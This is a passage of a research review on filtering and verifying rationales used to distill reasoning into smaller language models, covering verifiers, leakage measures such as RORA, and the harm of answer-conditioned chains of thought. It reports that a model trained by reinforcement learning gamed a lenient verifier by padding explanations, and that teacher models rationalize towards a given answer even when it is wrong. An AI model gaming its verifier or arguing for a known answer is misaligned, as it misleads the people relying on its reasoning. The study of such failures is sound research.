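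Each verifier then had to pick one of five solutions to a question: one with a valid rationale, two with a correct answer but a flawed rationale, and two with a wrong answer. The verifier trained on pasted answers picked the valid rationale about as often as chance (20%). The one trained on GPT-4's selection did significantly better than the one trained in the usual way. As the researchers mixed more valid rationales into the usual data, the verifier chose valid rationales more often but correct answers hardly more often, so a test of answers alone would not have shown the improvement.

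Using GPT-4 to check every rationale is expensive, so Kawabata and Sugawara proposed REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection), in which Llama-2 judges its own rationales in a knockout tournament. For each question, the tournament starts with eight rationales that reach the correct answer. Llama-2 compares each pair five times, with the order alternating, and the rationale with more votes advances. After seven matches, the winner becomes a "good" example for training the verifier.

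The table gives percentages for verifiers trained in the usual way and with REPS. ARC-Challenge has science questions, while DROP's questions are about a passage and often need arithmetic. For answer accuracy, the verifier chose among five newly sampled solutions.

| Dataset | Valid rationale chosen, usual training | Valid rationale chosen, REPS | Answer accuracy, usual training | Answer accuracy, REPS |
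|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.90 | 53.05 | 52.40 | 54.75 |
| DROP | 36.02 | 40.90 | 45.80 | 46.90 |
| StrategyQA | 30.13 | 38.96 | 67.10 | 67.25 |

REPS helped least on DROP, perhaps because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number, so a correct answer is better evidence of sound reasoning. Even with REPS, the verifier chose a flawed rationale for 61% of the StrategyQA questions. When the question was whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it, the verifier preferred a rationale that put the bird at 0.4 grams and the pea at 0.2 grams and concluded that they would balance.

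### How many flawed rationales remain after filtering?

A verifier can accept nearly all sound rationales, reject most flawed ones, and still leave a training set that is mostly flawed. Take 100 rationales with correct answers, of which 19 are sound, as in the StrategyQA experiment. The acceptance rates here are invented:

| Sound rationales accepted | Flawed rationales accepted | Sound kept | Flawed kept | Share of kept rationales that are sound |
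|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 17.1 | 24.3 | 41% |
| 100% | 30% | 19.0 | 24.3 | 44% |
| 90% | 10% | 17.1 | 8.1 | 68% |

If p is the share of rationales that are sound before filtering, s is the acceptance rate for sound ones and f the rate for flawed ones, the share that is sound after filtering is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Cutting the acceptance of flawed rationales from 30% to 10% raises the share of sound rationales in the filtered set a lot, while accepting every sound rationale barely raises it. The share that is sound before filtering matters even more. If that share is 84%, as in the physics solutions, the verifier in the first row produces a set that is 94% sound.

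Real verifiers can be much more lenient than the invented ones. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared verifiers that judge single steps. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones. ThinkPRM-7B accepted 83% and 49%, and GenPRM-7B 52% and 26%. These rates don't translate directly to whole rationales, but if Qwen-PRM-7B's did, filtering would raise the share of sound rationales only from 19% to 24%.

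Agrawal and colleagues trace this leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a common dataset of mathematics solutions with labelled steps, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A verifier trained on such data learns that most steps are fine. Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that could follow the same beginning, with the loss

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

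where r⁺ and r⁻ are the verifier's scores for the correct and the wrong step, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls only as the correct step's lead over the wrong one grows, so high scores for everything don't help. PRISM cut the acceptance of wrong steps from 69% to 47%.

Giving an LLM judge the correct answer might seem a cheap way to make it stricter. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight LLMs, which had to say whether each physics solution contained an error. With the answer, they caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions whose own answer was wrong. For solutions with correct answers, these were the average acceptance rates:

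| Information given to the judge | Solutions without errors accepted | Solutions with a false step accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 66% | 48% |
| Correct answer | 76% | 56% |

The judges apparently became more trusting of any solution that ended in the right answer. With only 24 flawed solutions, the rise from 48% to 56% could be chance, but there is no sign that knowing the answer helped them find bad reasoning. It did help with wrong-answer solutions, but an answer check has already removed those. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, also found little benefit when they gave four LLMs the correct answer before asking them to find redundant, invalid and incomplete steps. Of 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference.

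Mistakes in the answer key make judges miss more flawed solutions. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the judges a false "correct answer" that matched a flawed solution, the share of these solutions that the judges flagged fell by 66 percentage points. Such matches could arise naturally, because 16 of the 99 benchmark questions that the team reviewed closely had a wrong or physically defective reference answer.

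### Why picking the best of many also picks mistakes

Many filters score several rationales for each question and keep the one with the highest score. Sampling more rationales raises the chance of getting a good one, but also the chance that the verifier overrates a bad one. If a verifier mistakenly gives its top score to one rationale in 100, the chance of at least one such error is 4% with four samples and 47% with 64.

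A verifier that only accepts or rejects limits how much extra sampling can help. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a share p of the samples is sound, and the verifier accepts all of those and a share f of the flawed ones, the chance of picking a sound one approaches p / (p + (1 − p)f) as the number of samples grows. With p = 0.19 and f = 0.3, writing more rationales cannot raise that chance above 44%. Wrongly rejecting sound samples does less harm, because more sampling can make up for it.

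*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how verifier errors affect accuracy on school mathematics problems. A model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and a verifier picked one. With a perfect verifier, 77.2% of the picks were correct. This fell to 53.1% with 10% of the verifier's judgments reversed, and to 28.7% with 30% reversed. A verifier that checked only the format got 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

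The solutions a verifier accepts are more often flawed when the problem is hard. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked mathematics solutions that a verifier had accepted. They judged 28% wrong for problems where two attempts were enough to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. LLM judges found only a quarter to a half as many mistakes as the experts did.

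Accepted rationales are more often flawed on hard problems because the model produces fewer sound solutions to them. Suppose a verifier accepts all sound solutions and 10% of flawed ones. If half of the model's solutions to a problem are sound, 9% of the accepted ones are flawed, but that share rises to 66% if 5% of its solutions are sound. Generating more attempts at hard problems keeps those problems in the training set, but many of the added rationales will be flawed.

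REPS shows the same effect with a preference for length. Kawabata and Sugawara expected better selections when they increased the candidates from 4 to 64 and the comparisons per match from 3 to 20. Instead, the resulting verifiers chose valid rationales less often, and the selected rationales got longer. LLM judges tend to prefer longer texts, and voting over repeated comparisons removes random errors but strengthens this bias. For example, suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good rationales 60% of the time. A majority vote over five independent comparisons raises that to 68%. The longest of eight rationales then wins the tournament 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% if length made no difference.

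Limiting length would not stop every kind of padding. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of access rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A program can compute exactly which features decide each case, so the team could measure the true quality of every explanation. Given two explanations of different quality, an answer check ranked the worse one higher 50.4% of the time (counting each tie as half), no better than chance. A verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision ranked the worse one higher 20.8% of the time, because it did not penalize extra, irrelevant features.

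The team used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters to get high scores from this second verifier. The model's score reached 0.940 while its true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when only three decided the case, though word counts stayed ordinary. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards high scores much harder than filtering does, but a filter with the same flaw would also keep padded explanations.

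### Why does a leaked answer score well?

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, illustrate label leakage with the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse:

| Kind of rationale | Text |
|---|---|
| Facts | Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses. |
| Facts and answer | The same three sentences, then "The answer is True." |
| Restatement | Chuck Norris could ride a horse. |
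| Answer only | The answer is True. |

The restatement and the bare answer give no reason, but they can still score well if a verifier measures how well a model predicts the answer after reading the rationale. A model that reads "The answer is True" only has to copy a word, while a model that reads the facts has to combine them and may fail. The bare answer might raise the probability of "True" to, say, 0.99, and the facts only to 0.85. The step-contribution filter and MoRSD's selection, both described earlier, share this weakness because they reward rationales that make the answer easy to predict.

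Researchers have developed four measures that deal with leakage in increasingly elaborate ways. The simplest, rationale quality (RQ), makes no allowance for it. A model answers each question with and without the rationale, and RQ is the gain in accuracy:

RQ = (1/n) Σ [C(q, r) − C(q)],

where n is the number of questions and C is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if not. If accuracy is 60% from the questions alone and 95% with the rationales, RQ is 0.35. Rationales that state the answer could raise it to 0.40, the highest possible value here.

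LAS, which came up earlier as a test of whether a student's rationales match its answers, separates leaking rationales from the rest. A rationale counts as leaking if a model can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. LAS is the average of the gains in the two groups:

LAS = (G_leaking + G_non-leaking) / 2.

Suppose 900 rationales leak and have an average gain of 0.4, while the other 100 have an average gain of 0.1. The plain average is 0.37, but LAS is 0.25 because it gives each group half the weight. Leaking rationales therefore still affect the score, and LAS is undefined if every rationale leaks. The grouping is also crude, because a sound rationale that makes the answer obvious counts as leaking.

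Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead compare each rationale with a sentence that only restates the question and answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, this baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

REV = log P(a | r, b) − log P(a | b),

where a is the answer, r the rationale and b the baseline. One model learns to predict the answer from the rationale and the baseline together, and another from the baseline alone. If the rationale raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is 0.47. A rationale that adds nothing to the baseline should score about 0, and one that points to a different answer should score below 0.

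REV's weakness is that its baseline already contains the answer. If a model can predict the answer from the baseline with near certainty, even an excellent rationale adds almost nothing. This is a particular problem for yes/no questions, where the baseline's restatement makes the answer obvious. The original question also isn't a separate input to the models, so a rationale that just repeats it can score highly.

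### Removing the words that leak

RORA tries to measure what a rationale contributes apart from its leaking words. It has three steps:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so it relies on telltale words. A program averages each word's influence over the whole dataset and marks the most influential words as leaks.
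2. A language model rewrites the marked words to fit each possible answer in turn, which produces one copy of the dataset per answer. In one copy, for example, every leaking phrase suggests "True", and in the other, every leaking phrase suggests "False". The correct answers stay the same, so these phrases no longer predict them.
3. An evaluation model trains on all the copies with a loss that discourages it from using anything that works in one copy but not in another.

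The loss is

L = Σₑ Lₑ + λ · (penalty),

where Lₑ is the ordinary prediction loss on copy e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is high when the model could do better on a particular copy by scaling its predictions up or down. It is therefore lowest when the same predictions work equally well on every copy.

Deleting the leaking words would work less well, because the gap can be a clue. For example, a gap before a verb may show that a word like "didn't" is missing.

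The final score compares this model with another that sees only the question:

RORA = average of [log P₁(a | q, r) − log P₂(a | q)].

This is like RQ with probabilities in place of right and wrong answers, except that P₁ comes from a model trained to ignore leaks.

### Which measure agrees best with people?

Jiang and colleagues scored the four kinds of rationale on StrategyQA. A good measure should score the facts well above the restatement and the bare answer, and adding the answer to the facts should make little difference. The measures use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

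| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranked the rationales in the right order, and this depended on its protections against leakage. Without them, the score for the bare answer rose from 0.038 to 0.673, while the score for the facts barely changed (from 0.115 to 0.121).

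They also compared the measures with human ratings of rationales that four language models had written for 229 questions. Three people rated each one from −1 (does not support the answer) to 3 (supports it with sufficient new information):

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
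| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |
| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |

RORA and RQ ranked the four models as people did, LAS swapped the top two, and REV put the weakest model first. RQ did well even though it ignores leakage, so ranking models of such different ability is an easy test. Filtering depends on scores for individual rationales, where RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. RORA's correlation is still too weak to rely on its score for any single rationale.

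REV does better on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a different phrase each time. In their own study of commonsense questions, Chen and colleagues compared human-written rationales with three sets from a T5 model. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as human raters, but LAS and RQ did not. On similar questions, Jiang and colleagues found that human explanations scored well above restatements on both REV and RORA, while the bare answer scored at least as high as the explanations on LAS and RQ.

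### What does RORA miss?

RORA doesn't test whether a rationale is true or consistent. The human ratings don't either, because raters were instructed not to judge facts by their own knowledge and to accept that the given answer might be wrong. One rationale in the study explains why the Great Wall of China could stretch from the Dodgers to the White Sox, baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago. It lists the teams' home cities and gives the wall's length as 1,948 kilometres. The wall is many times longer than that, and the two cities are about 2,800 kilometres apart, so a wall of the stated length wouldn't reach. The rationale adds new and relevant information, which RORA rewards, but the key fact is false and would support the opposite answer.

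## Why can a rationale that passes every check still teach a bad habit?

A rationale can be true and relevant and still be a poor example to learn from if the teacher model already had the answer when writing it. A student model trained on such rationales learns to argue towards an answer it already has, which won't work on new questions, where it has to find the answer itself.

The answer check can't detect this, because a rationale written to reach the correct answer nearly always reaches it. The 16-point loss mentioned earlier came from chains of thought that had all passed this check.

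### Why do researchers show the teacher the answer?

Showing the teacher the answer keeps hard questions that an answer check would otherwise remove. Giving the teacher more attempts doesn't always keep them. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *HEAL* that Qwen3-32B never solved about 13% of the hard problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, even with 64 attempts at each.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, made the practice well known. Their model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and is both teacher and student. Each round of training has four steps:

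1. GPT-J writes a rationale and an answer for each training question, following a few worked examples.
2. It tries the questions it got wrong again, this time with the correct answer marked in the prompt. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt has "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart".
3. A program keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
4. The researchers remove the hints and train the original GPT-J on these rationales, as if it had written them all unaided. The new model starts the next round.

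On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained on answers alone, 68.8% with this method without hints, and 72.5% with hints. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. The mathematics result is weak evidence about the effect of hints, because hints yielded rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems.

Zelikman and colleagues also noticed a fault they call hint short-cutting. In some runs, they left hints in part of the training data so that the model wouldn't forget how to use them. One question was where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then ended with "Therefore, the answer is train station." That was the listed answer, so the rationale would pass an answer check.

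Showing the teacher the answer is still common. SCOTT does it, and so does *Beyond the Answer* (2026), where the teacher repairs a student's failed reasoning. In the prompt for *Beyond the Answer*, the answer is described as "a checking hint, not evidence", and the teacher is told not to mention it.

### The same problems with and without the answer

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, by Jungseob Lee and colleagues, measures how much the practice harms the trained model. The team had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems under two prompts. One showed only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the chains that reached the correct answer, for the 935 problems that Qwen3-8B had solved under both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each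 set of chains, with the same training settings.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. MATH-500 has competition problems, Minerva has university-level science problems, and the AIME problems are from 2024 and 2025.

| Test | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
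| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training. Training on the answer-blind chains therefore gave no measurable improvement, and training on the answer-conditioned ones made the model worse. The penalty was zero on MATH-500's easiest level and about 20 points on its two hardest.

This is strong evidence that how a teacher produces a chain matters even when the chain's answer is right. But the chains had passed only the answer check, so a step verifier might have rejected some of them.

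### What is wrong with the answer-conditioned chains?

The clearest difference between answer-conditioned and answer-blind chains is how early the correct answer appears. Lee and colleagues found that it appeared within the first fifth of the chain in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned chains and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones.

The student trained on answer-conditioned chains picked up the habit of stating its answer early. On MATH-500, where neither student could see the answers, it stated its own answer in the first fifth of the chain 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. Part of this gap arises because its chains are longer, so the first fifth contains more text. The gap shrinks to 2 to 4 points when the comparison uses a fixed number of characters and includes only problems that both students and the untrained model solved.

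It also gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Its training chains were shorter than the answer-blind student's, but the chains it wrote were longer. Apparently it had learned to explain an answer it already had, and when it didn't have one, it kept writing without settling on one.

Shorter training chains alone might have caused the penalty. To test this, the team cut each answer-blind chain to the length of the answer-conditioned chain for the same problem, keeping the correct answer. A student trained on the shortened chains scored 95.0%, so length wasn't the cause.

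Next, they divided the answer-conditioned chains into early and late ones and trained a separate student on each group. For comparison, they trained two more students on the answer-blind chains for the same problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one seed:

| Answer-conditioned chain states the answer | Problems | Student trained on answer-blind chains | Student trained on answer-conditioned chains | Penalty |
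|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 438 | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| Late or not at all | 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The penalty is 21.2 points larger for the early chains in this seed, and 16.9 points larger on average over three seeds. Filtering out the early chains therefore helps, but the remaining chains still do some harm.

The team then edited each early chain by deleting the line where the answer first appears, which is about 1.4% of a typical chain. A student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points, or 83%. The paper doesn't report deleting some other line for comparison, but removing so little text at random seems unlikely to help so much.

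Finally, they kept the answer in the teacher's prompt and changed only the instruction:

| Instruction to the teacher | Student's MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 |
| Derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 |
| A neutral instruction that the paper calls "final-check" | 93.7 |
| A neutral instruction that the paper calls "out-of-band" | 94.3 |
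| No answer shown | 95.1 |

Most of the harm came from asking the teacher to argue towards the answer, and much less came from showing it the answer. The two neutral instructions may still do slightly more harm than the table shows. The team trained the students for those two instructions with a different memory setting, and an answer-blind student trained with that setting scored 96.2% in its single run.

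### Does the penalty appear with other models and tasks?

In these experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained on its own chains. The team also trained a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, on Qwen3-8B's chains. It scored 85.7% with answer-blind chains and 78.9% with answer-conditioned ones, an average penalty of 6.9 points. The penalties for the three seeds were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points, so this result is much less certain than the others. Both scores were also below the 92.6% the student had scored before training.

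Results varied less across teachers. Training Qwen3-8B on answer-conditioned chains lowered its score by 14.8 points when a Nemotron model wrote the chains and by 10.2 points when a GLM model wrote them.

The penalty also appeared in programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution and the filter kept only programs that passed their tests. Answer-conditioned chains lowered the student's score by 9.5 points on the MBPP+ programming tasks and by 9.2 on the HumanEval+ tasks, though the HumanEval+ result has a large margin of error. In 13.0% of these chains, the teacher copied part of the reference solution into the first fifth of its reasoning, compared with 1.3% of the answer-blind chains, where any match was a coincidence.

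Lee and colleagues also found they could estimate the penalty before training a student. They measured how much more often a model states the answer early when it is shown the answer, then trained the model on its own reasoning chains. The table compares this increase with the later penalty on MATH-500. For four models, they predicted the penalty in advance from the results of models they had already tested.

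| Model | Increase in early answers (points) | Predicted penalty | Actual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | | 16.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | | 1.2 |

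The correlation is 0.96, though with eight models the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.79. The team left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because it scored below 5% after training on either set of chains.

A model can improve with training and still show a penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6% to 82.4% when trained on answer-conditioned chains, but to 89.7% when trained on answer-blind ones.

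The main experiment is also harsher than normal practice, because every chain in one set is answer-conditioned, even for problems the teacher could solve unaided. When the team followed STaR and used hints only for problems the teacher had failed, 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's training chains were answer-conditioned. The student scored 91.2%, compared with 95.2% without those chains. If the harm were proportional to the share of answer-conditioned chains, the score would have dropped by about 7.4 points instead of 4.0, so the extra problems may have had some value, but not enough to justify adding them.

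### What does this mean for classification tasks?

The same students showed no penalty on two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the answer-blind student scored 54.8% and the answer-conditioned one 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they scored 37.6% and 40.2% respectively. Lee and colleagues suggest that the harm is limited to tasks where a model must derive the answer instead of selecting it.

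Most experiments on shortcuts use tasks with only a few possible answers, such as NLI or labelling offensive posts, and their rationales are often a single sentence. These rationales contain little derivation to lose, so we shouldn't expect a 16-point penalty on such tasks. Ludan and colleagues' results support this. GPT-3 was given the correct label when it wrote their explanations, and training on them still made the model rely less on planted cues.

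But the multiple-choice results don't show that answer-conditioning is safe for classification. These students had trained only on mathematics, and no model in the experiment trained on answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions. The tests also measure only ordinary accuracy.

Teacher models often generate arguments for the answer in their prompt, even when it is wrong and the question is multiple-choice. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, replaced the correct answer in a teacher's prompt with a wrong one. On 44 science questions, the teacher chose that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from its own mistakes. On 40 biology questions, the figures were 62.5% and 14%.

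A teacher labelling posts could likewise justify a correct label by pointing to the username, as in the earlier example. For classification, the main risk is therefore that the student learns poor reasons for correct answers, rather than that it forgets how to derive them. How often this happens is unknown.

### Does it help to tell the teacher to hide the answer?

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that telling a teacher to hide the answer can increase the answer's influence on what it writes. They used requests that people had sent to chatbots, so the "answer" here is a complete response, and the teacher writes the reasoning that might have led to it. They measured the response's influence in three ways:

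- **Word overlap** is the share of the response's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning.
- **Influence on each token** is how much easier the next token is to predict when the response is visible.
- **Recoverability** is how much easier the response is to predict after reading the reasoning.

The second measure is

(1/T) Σ [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, response, text so far)],

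where T is the number of tokens and H is entropy, which is high when many different tokens could plausibly come next. If the entropy at some point is 1.5 without the response and 1.1 with it, that token adds 0.4 to the sum.

The team rescaled the scores, using reasoning written without the response as the low reference point and the response itself as the high one:

| Instruction | Word overlap | Influence on each token | Recoverability |
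|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with stronger wording | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the teacher to hide the response slightly reduced the overlap but increased the influence on each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and then can't stop. They suggest a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

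There may be a simpler reason. Once the reasoning reveals part of the response, later tokens are easier to predict from the text alone, so seeing the response helps less. Hiding the response keeps the benefit of seeing it large, which would raise the score even if the teacher reasoned in the same way.

In their own method, the teacher first writes a skeleton, a list of steps with tags such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack". Each step describes what to do without giving the result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. All three scores fell, even though the teacher can see the response throughout. In a second version, the team trained the teacher to write in this format, because a prompted teacher sometimes left out tags or put results in the skeleton.

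These are the scores of Qwen3-8B students. ArenaHard has open-ended requests and MultiChallenge has conversations with several turns:

| Instruction to the teacher | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with stronger wording | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
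| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, trained teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| No training | | | 58.1 | 70.0 |

The skeleton helped on every test, while hiding the answer helped slightly on some and hurt on MultiChallenge. All the students did far worse on AIME than the untrained model. We can't attribute the whole drop to the visible answers, because the training data had little mathematics at this level and these results include no answer-blind student.

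A smaller experiment with 16,000 requests did include a neutral prompt. On ArenaHard, answer-blind reasoning scored 45.2, compared with 44.0 for the neutral prompt and 48.2 for the skeleton. The neutral prompt therefore lowered the score by about a point, much as Lee and colleagues' neutral instructions did.

The two papers started from different prompts, which may explain why they seem to disagree about hiding the answer. Lee and colleagues started from a prompt that asked the teacher to argue for the answer, and an instruction similar to the one Peng and colleagues used recovered most of the lost accuracy. Peng and colleagues started from a neutral prompt. In Lee and colleagues' results, neutral instructions also did better than telling the teacher to save the answer for the end. Both papers therefore suggest that a neutral instruction is a sensible default if the teacher has to see the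 answer.

### Filtering out jumps to the answer

HEAL uses answer-conditioned chains but tries to remove the worst ones. For the hardest problems, the teacher first attempts a solution unaided. A program finds the step in the first third of that attempt where the teacher's uncertainty rises most, and keeps the text before it. The teacher is then given the answer and continues from that point.

The filter then looks for places where a chain suddenly arrives at the answer. For each step, it computes

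suspicion = perplexity of the step / (−log P(answer | question, text up to and including the step) + 0.01).

The numerator is high if the step is surprising, and the denominator is close to zero if the answer is nearly certain afterwards. For example, an ordinary step with a perplexity of 3 that leaves the answer with a probability of 0.2 has a suspicion score of 3 / 1.62 = 1.9. A step that gives the answer abruptly might have a perplexity of 6 and raise the probability to 0.95, for a score of 6 / 0.061 = 98. The filter skips the last two steps, where the answer is supposed to appear, and scores each chain by its most suspicious remaining step. It then removes the 20% of chains with the highest scores.

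The filters described earlier that reward a rationale for making the answer easy to predict would favour a sudden jump, while HEAL's filter counts it against the rationale. But a real insight can also be surprising and settle the question at once, so HEAL's filter will remove some good chains.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 30 chains from each source, looking for invalid reasoning and for reliance on the given answer:

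| Chains | Faulty, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 1 |
| Answer shown from the start, before filtering | 5 |
| Answer shown from the start, after filtering | 2 |
| Answer shown partway through, before filtering | 8 |
| Answer shown partway through, after filtering | 3 |
| Removed by the filter | 17 |

The filter removed faulty chains more often than sound ones, although 13 of the 30 rejected chains were acceptable. The samples are small, and GPT-5.4 may have missed faults.

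The student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 54.0% on AIME 2024 with the full method and 42.1% without the filter. On MATH-500, the scores were 90.6% and 88.5%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 2.1-point gain on MATH-500 may be closer to the filter's usual benefit.

Even without the filter, the student scored higher on AIME 2024 than the 34.2% of a student trained only on answer-blind chains, although the teacher made as many attempts in both cases. This looks like the opposite of Lee and colleagues' result with hints for failed problems. However, HEAL also introduces the chains in stages, from easy to hard, and its student began with much more room to improve. Answer-conditioned chains may be worth their drawbacks when they cover problems that would otherwise be missing from a weak student's training data.

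### Can anyone tell from the text alone?

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, argue that observation can't distinguish a rationale that produced an answer from one that a model wrote to fit it. Let x be the question, r the rationale and y the answer. If the rationale comes first and leads to the answer, the probability of seeing all three is

P(x) · P(r | x) · P(y | x, r).

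If the model chooses the answer first and then writes a rationale for it, the probability is

P(x) · P(y | x) · P(r | x, y).

By the rules of probability, these two expressions can describe exactly the same data, so a filter that uses only questions, rationales and answers cannot tell them apart, however many examples it gets. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, such as changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes, or swapping the answer as Ma and colleagues did.

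Ye and colleagues instead propose testing the rationale on similar problems. A language model turns the rationale into a program, replaces the numbers with those from another problem, and runs it. The filter keeps a rationale if its program usually gives the right answer on the new problems.

In the earlier problem about Jesse's carpet, the answer is (11 × 15) − 16 = 149. An invented bad rationale might subtract 16 because a room has four walls and 4² = 16. That gives the right answer here, but if Jesse had 20 square feet of carpet and the room were 10 by 12 feet, the correct method would give 100 and the bad one 104.

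The team tested the filter by putting the selected rationales in prompts, without training a student model. On the hardest version of a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.3% with these rationales and 58.1% with rationales checked only for a correct answer. On GSM8K, the difference was 0.2 points.

This test shows whether a method works on similar problems, but not whether the model used it to reach the original answer. A model could guess an answer and then write a sound method for reaching it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test doesn't prove a rationale is faithful, and that a shortcut that works on all the similar problems would also pass.

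Lee and colleagues' results show where the argument from probability stops applying. The two ways of writing can produce identical data, but in practice teacher models state the answer early more often when they are arguing for a known one. That difference was enough to predict the penalty for whole models.

It is much less useful for judging a single chain. For Qwen3-8B, 47.4% of answer-conditioned chains and 26.6% of answer-blind chains are early, so in an equal mix of the two, 64% of the early chains would be answer-conditioned. A filter that removed every early chain would also discard 26.6% of the answer-blind ones.

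An early answer isn't always harmful either. For the problems in the early group, 48.9% of the answer-blind chains also stated the answer early, yet the student trained on them scored 94.0%. An early answer that the teacher worked out or guessed may do the student little harm, while one copied from the prompt does a lot. The two can look alike, but whoever runs the pipeline can tell them apart by recording which prompt produced each chain.

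## Does the small model learn from what a rationale says or from its form?

Small models learn from both, and how much each matters depends on the task. On long arithmetic problems, training on rationales from other problems works no better than training on answers alone. On mazes, irrelevant rationales work about as well as correct ones, and in question answering, wrong rationales have sometimes worked better than correct ones. When irrelevant or wrong rationales work this well, a gain in accuracy is not evidence that the small model learned the reasons in its rationales.

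Researchers test this by changing the content of the training rationales while keeping their form, for example by giving each question a rationale written for another question. They then need to compare the resulting small model with one trained on the original rationales and one trained on answers alone. The answers-only comparison is needed because a model that does well despite altered rationales may have had a task easy enough to learn without any rationales.

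### Early tests with irrelevant explanations

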